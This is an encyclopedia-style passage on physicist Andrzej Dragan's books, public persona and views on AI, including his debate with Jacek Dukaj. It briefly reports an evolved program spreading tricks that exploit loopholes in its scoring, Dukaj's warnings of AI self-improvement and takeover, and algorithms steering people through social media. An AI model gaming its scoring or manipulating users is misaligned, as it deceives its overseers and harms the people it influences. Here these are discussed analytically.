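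In June 2026 Dragan joked to users of Wykop that photography had once been the best-paid job in the world, because with a little luck 1/125 of a second's work could pay for a good car. He added that budgets like that were gone for good.

### The *Kwantechizm* books

The title of Dragan's popular physics book, *Kwantechizm*, merges the Polish words for "quantum" and "catechism". Otwarte published the second version, *Kwantechizm 2.0, czyli klatka na ludzi* ("Quantechism 2.0, or a cage for people"), on 11 February 2022, according to MDWiki. Dragan seems to count the two versions as one book. His 2023 CV from the Silesian University of Technology credits him with two books, which fits *Kwantechizm* and his relativity textbook. After the publication of *Quo vAIdis*, his website now credits him with three.

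In a joke typical of his approach, Dragan writes in the book that every stick has two ends, and that they are not equally far away. The first half is a Polish proverb, roughly equivalent to "it cuts both ways", which he treats as a statement about a physical stick.

Four years after the second edition, the historian Roszkowski (2026) responded to this line in *Kto nas tu wsadził?* ("Who put us in here?"), a column for the conservative weekly *Do Rzeczy*. He wrote that of course the ends are not equally far away, unless one adds "from each other", and that distance always needs a point of reference. Citing relativity, he added that people who move change the whole system of coordinates around them, so everything shortens or lengthens according to their speed.

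Roszkowski is right about the point of reference, but relativity doesn't help him with the stick. A stick of length L moving lengthwise past an observer at speed v measures

$$L'=L\sqrt{1-v^2/c^2}$$

A one-metre stick moving at 0.6c measures 80 centimetres, and no moving stick measures longer than it does at rest. Each half of the one-metre stick shrinks to 40 centimetres, so an observer level with its midpoint is still equally far from both ends. At any speed, the distances differ because of where the observer is. Dragan's line is therefore a remark about perspective and needs no modern physics.

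In the Vice interview, Dragan argued that most scientific discoveries are hard to believe rather than hard to understand, and that great minds, including Einstein, rejected quantum theory because they didn't believe it. He advised giving up beliefs and keeping to the facts. His argument is a good summary of why relativity and quantum theory seem strange, but it is unfair to Einstein, who accepted that quantum theory's predictions worked and argued in detail that the theory was incomplete.

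### Lectures and public manner

Dragan has also reached people outside physics through public talks. His University of Warsaw page has a section for lectures on YouTube, and he has appeared at events that combine science and the arts, such as the Copernicus Festival and the 2022 festival in Szczecin. Organisers present him as a rebel. The Szczecin biography mentions his teenage years in "cracker groups", which removed copy protection from software, and says he is now shaking up science. It also describes his co-author Artur Ekert as a Nobel Prize nominee, which outsiders can't check because the Nobel institutions keep nominations secret for 50 years.

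Dragan provokes mainly by dismissing things others revere, including his own art. He told Bak that photography was not deep or important and had "no real wisdom attached". He found talk of Photoshop damaging photography's soul ridiculous, and his best advice was to take no advice. He told Vice that inspiration was "a terrible thing" and should be avoided, because an artist inspired by two works can do little but mix them. Napolitano quotes him describing his pictures as the product of his "excretory system". He said he had eaten and digested reality and was now serving it to the viewer on a plate.

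Dragan seems genuinely modest about his photography. Bochenek noted that Dragan insisted in every interview that he was a physicist first, and that photography and film were hobbies he might tire of at any moment. His attitude to prizes is less clear. He told Bak that people win awards because they care about fame, and that appreciation of his work was enough for him, but his website lists many awards. The Production Paradise showcase contrasts his "dark and sinister" portraits with a friendly and curious personality, although it was meant to find him clients.

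### Stepping back in June 2026

On 4 June 2026 Dragan introduced himself to Wykop's users as a theoretical physicist who did photography and film on the side. He wrote that he had been trying for some time to limit his public presence, but would gladly make an exception for them. The post, on Wykop's *Profil* page, received 1,559 votes and about 150 comments within a day.

In the question session on 24 June, one user asked whether any critic had yet shown Dragan's work on superluminal observers to be worthless. He replied that the first of the five papers had drawn four or five critical comments, none of which had convinced him and his colleagues, and he called the discussion healthy for physics. When another user asked how much he earned, Dragan answered only with the joke about photographers' pay, which readers voted down to −34.

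When a third user wished Dragan further success in popularising science, Dragan thanked him and said he was now counting on his colleagues to do that, because he had already talked more than enough. He had meanwhile started work on an album of his old portraits.

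## How he came to speak about AI and what he argues

Dragan had been commenting publicly on artificial intelligence for roughly two years when he told Wykop's users in June 2026 that he had talked more than enough. He had been programming for much longer. In his introductory post on Wykop, he wrote that "in the previous millennium" he had been active in the demoscene of the Amiga, a home computer that hobbyists prized for its graphics and sound.

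*Quo vAIdis* begins with a program Dragan wrote in his youth. The computer scientist Janusz Zalewski describes it in *Lektury obowiązkowe* ("Required reading"), his review of the book for the Polish Information Processing Society (PTI). As the program evolved, it learned clever behaviour that Dragan "hadn't thought of".

Evolving programs usually work like animal breeding. The programmer creates many random variants of a behaviour, scores them, discards the worst, copies the best with small random changes, and repeats this for many generations. A trick that nobody planned can spread because it scores well, even if it only exploits a loophole in the scoring. Dragan's surprise is therefore weak evidence that his program was intelligent. But it does show that someone can write every line of a program without knowing what it will do, a point he later made about modern AI.

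An early record of his views is "The End of Man", a debate with the Polish science-fiction writer Jacek Dukaj on the YouTube channel mk_thisisit. It probably took place around the beginning of 2024. TubeGraph, a site that posts machine-made summaries of videos, gives no date but mentions the approval of a gene therapy for sickle-cell disease as recent news, and Britain approved the first such therapy in November 2023 and the United States in December. In the debate, Dragan already defined intelligence as he later did in the book.

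Otwarte published *Quo vAIdis* in October 2025. The title inserts "AI" into *Quo vadis* ("Where are you going?"), a novel by Henryk Sienkiewicz that most Poles know from school. In the foreword, Dragan asks whether artificial intelligence is real intelligence.

### Whether language models are parrots

A large language model learns by predicting the next word, or part of a word, in an enormous amount of text. In 2021 Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and two colleagues called such models "stochastic parrots", by which they meant that the models string together likely sequences of words without reference to meaning.

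According to Zalewski, Dragan starts with ways of fooling ChatGPT. He then asks whether it only retrieves correct answers from its vast stock of text or can also solve problems that its training data didn't contain. He answers that the models of 2025 did much more than manipulate statistics, and points to experiments in which AI tools handled problems whose exact wording was not in their training data.

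A model chooses its words by probability, but this is compatible with reasoning, which helps Dragan's case. The calculation behind a probability can be as complex as the task requires. For instance, a model has to multiply to reliably predict the last line of a long multiplication.

His experiments are harder to assess. A model's training data may lack a certain question about 17 pears but contain thousands like it about apples. Dragan would call the step from apples to pears an analogy, and a defender of the parrot view would call it recombination. They disagree partly about how unfamiliar a problem must be before solving it counts as reasoning. Readers would need the original studies to judge that, but the book has no references. Zalewski wrote that he would throw out any student who brought him a draft with such gaps, whatever its content.

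### Intelligence as compression

Dragan treats the ability to find analogies as a mark of intelligence, an idea with a history in AI research. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, the guest on the Lex Fridman Podcast episode *Melanie Mitchell*, worked on Copycat, a model of the mind that puts analogy at the core of human thought. Copycat dealt with puzzles such as "If abc changes to abd, what should ijk change to?" Most people answer ijl, because the rule "replace the last letter with the next one in the alphabet" fits both cases.

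One rule then replaces two separate facts, which is how analogy leads to compression. For example, the squares of the whole numbers from 1 to 1,000, written one after another, fill 5,543 digits. The phrase "squares of the numbers from 1 to 1000" takes 37 characters, about 150 times fewer, and anyone who can multiply can recover the whole list from it. They can also use the same rule to continue the list with 1,002,001, while someone who had only memorised the digits would have to stop at a million.

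Dragan's historical example is Copernicus, who used the same observations as earlier astronomers but described the motion of the planets much more simply. In Ptolemy's Earth-centred system, each of the five known planets had a circle that matched the Sun's yearly motion. Copernicus replaced these five motions with one, the Earth's yearly orbit around the Sun. His system was less simple than the example suggests, because he kept many small extra circles, and its predictions were not much better than Ptolemy's. Kepler later removed most of those circles by introducing elliptical orbits.

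The connection with language models is mathematical. In an ideal code, a word to which a model gave probability p takes up −log₂ p bits, so the length of a whole text is

$$L=-\sum_i \log_2 p(w_i\mid w_1,\dots,w_{i-1})$$

where wᵢ is the i-th word and each probability depends on the words before it. After "Warsaw is the capital of", a model that gives "Poland" a 90 per cent chance needs only 0.15 bits to record it. A model that considers 1,024 words equally likely needs 10 bits. Training a model to predict the next word means making L smaller, so a better predictor is also a better compressor.

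Marcus Hutter, a researcher at Google DeepMind, set up a contest on this principle in 2006. The Lex Fridman Podcast episode *Marcus Hutter* describes the Hutter Prize as 50,000 euros for compressing human knowledge without loss. The text comes from Wikipedia, and the program that unpacks it counts towards the total size, so contestants can't hide the text inside the program. Dragan uses the prize to support his claim that intelligence is measurable.

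The contest suits small programs better than the models Dragan writes about. A model with 100 billion adjustable numbers of two bytes each occupies 200 gigabytes, so it can't win a contest to shrink one gigabyte of Wikipedia, however well it predicts. It is fairer to compare the model's size with that of its training text. Ten trillion word fragments fill about 40 terabytes, 200 times the size of the model, so it can't have stored all of them word for word. It may still have memorised many passages, but it kept only an imperfect copy of the rest, whereas Hutter's contest requires a perfect one.

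Compression also leaves out choosing what to do, which is part of what people mean by intelligence. Hutter's own mathematical theory of an intelligent agent, AIXI, combines the search for short descriptions with reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards which actions to take. And nobody can compute the shortest possible description of an arbitrary text, so a contest can rank compressors but can't measure how far the winner is from perfect.

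### Systems their makers do not understand

The second part of *Quo vAIdis* explains how neural networks work. A network multiplies its input by a long series of adjustable numbers, called weights, to produce an output. During training, backpropagation works back from each error to calculate how much each weight contributed, and the training program adjusts the weights slightly. After a vast number of adjustments, the network does its job, although no engineer chose any individual weight.

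Dragan then explains convolutional networks, which scan every part of an image for the same pattern, and recurrent networks, which process a sequence one step at a time. He ends with the transformer, the design behind ChatGPT, which can relate each word directly to all the words before it. Zalewski, who had read many books on the subject, found these explanations unprecedentedly precise and surprisingly simple.

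This way of building AI is the basis for Dragan's claim that people have learned to create it without understanding how it works. An undated announcement of one of his talks, Perspektywy Women in Tech Summit's *Always the provocateur, prof. Dragan uncompromisingly tears down our illusions*, illustrates the claim with chess programs that beat grandmasters although their programmers might not know how to play. That is a slight exaggeration, because somebody has to program how the pieces move, but nobody has to program strategy into a network that learns by playing against itself.

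Engineers know a network's design and training method completely, and researchers can work out what some of its parts do, but they can't yet explain its answers in enough detail to predict how it will behave in unfamiliar situations. Dragan's claim about understanding is right in this sense, and his evolving program is a fair small-scale model of the problem.

### The debate with Jacek Dukaj

Dukaj had been writing about AI before ChatGPT existed. In *Sztuczna inteligencja*, an essay for the Polish Civic Congress dated 10 February 2022, he argued that AI's decisions would benefit people because they would be more rational and more profitable than human ones (Dukaj, 2022). He saw AI as neither a malicious machine nor a tool of tyrants, but he thought that people who let it optimise everything for their welfare would inevitably stop being authors of their own lives. He wondered whether anyone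 would still see this as a problem in two or three generations.

TubeGraph reports that in the debate he defined intelligence as operations on symbols. He said this process began when humans first exchanged symbols, and that no single mind has ever been aware of all of it. He illustrated this with the Chinese room, the philosopher John Searle's thought experiment in which a person who knows no Chinese answers messages in Chinese by following a rulebook. Dragan said that calling the room intelligent was nonsense and offered his own definition of intelligence, based on analogies and compression.

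That answer is hard to reconcile with his defence of language models. With enough paper and time, a clerk could work through a model's multiplications by hand without understanding any of the conversation. The clerk would be in a Chinese room, and the rulebook would be the kind of compressed description of language that Dragan counts as intelligent. If he replied that intelligence lies in discovering the rules rather than following them, a finished model would be intelligent only to the extent that it still discovers new patterns while it answers.

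Dragan also argued that intelligence and consciousness are independent, since an algorithm that compresses data shows intelligence but has no feelings. He can therefore reject the parrot view without believing that chatbots are conscious. The two men went on to discuss whether AI might one day feel pain. The summary includes the observation that a convincing claim of mental pain is hard to distinguish from real pain, but doesn't attribute it to either man.

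### Forecasts, provocations and policy

In his clearest forecast in the debate, Dragan expected people to copy the brain in silicon before they could travel far into space, because he thought deep-space travel was the harder problem. By then, artificial minds would have replaced humans, and beings without flesh would make the journey. TubeGraph records no date for any of this, so the forecast can't be proved wrong for a long time.

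He also reminded the audience that most species go extinct. This is true, but it is a poor guide to the near future. A typical mammal species lasts about a million years, so its chance of dying out in any given century is roughly one in 10,000. Anyone who expects AI to end humanity soon therefore needs an argument about AI rather than about the fate of other species.

Some of his remarks are not predictions, such as when he called himself irresponsible and said he was driven by curiosity, not the good of humanity. He talks about photography and prizes in a similar way, and these remarks are best read as a provocation, though perhaps a sincere one.

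Dukaj gave the more explicit warnings. He imagined humans subordinate to other beings and mentioned predictions that AI would begin to improve itself exponentially within two or three years. He thought only a catastrophe that returned humanity to the Stone Age could stop the process. TubeGraph doesn't identify who said that AI would take over more human work each year, or that its role as a tool was unstable and could turn into control over people, so these claims can't count as Dragan's forecasts. Neither can the prediction of an "automatic scientist" that would produce its own scientific statements.

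According to the Perspektywy Women in Tech Summit announcement, Dragan warns that algorithms already understand human psychology better than people do and use social media to steer people's behaviour. Even if "understand" is too strong a word, the practical warning holds, because a system can influence someone by predicting which video will keep them watching, without having a theory of the mind.

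Dragan issues these warnings without proposing to regulate AI, slow its development or protect jobs. The closest he comes to a policy is his suggestion on television that his colleagues' research should receive funding. Zalewski mentions this suggestion with evident irritation and gives no details. The summit's organisers present the lack of prescriptions as a strength and praise Dragan for not moralising or feeding everyday fears.

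### Responses

Zalewski almost didn't open the book because he had just watched Dragan's television interview. As he tells it, Dragan showed off with pretentious statements to an adoring host and repeatedly held the book's illegible black cover up to the camera. Zalewski remarked that people who speak loudly, quickly and with supreme confidence aren't always right. He began to change his mind after a few pages, and ended by calling the book "a real pearl", though somewhat carelessly edited. His praise carries some weight because he knows the field and was annoyed with Dragan when he started reading.

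Marcin Marciniak, a mathematician and dean at the University of Gdańsk, is another Polish academic who has spoken about these questions. He told naTemat in *AI przejmie kontrolę nad światem?* ("Will AI take control of the world?") that warnings about the destructive power of AI usually appear just when a company is announcing a new model. This is a reason to be wary of companies' warnings, but it applies less to Dragan, a physicist with no model to sell.

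The AI researcher Włodzisław Duch is closer to Dragan. In his lecture *From calculators to digital intelligent beings*, given in Warsaw on 21 November 2025, Duch (2025) asked whether AI agents were new intelligent beings and predicted a "technological tsunami". Przemysław Biecek, who also works on AI, took the opposite tone in the popular science magazine Delta (2026). He organised a vote on the most spectacular AI blunder of 2025 to counter the story that machines will soon do every task better than people and have a will and consciousness of their own. Such blunders are good evidence against that story, but Dragan's case against the parrot view doesn't depend on the story, because a system can make absurd mistakes in some tasks and still solve unfamiliar problems in others.
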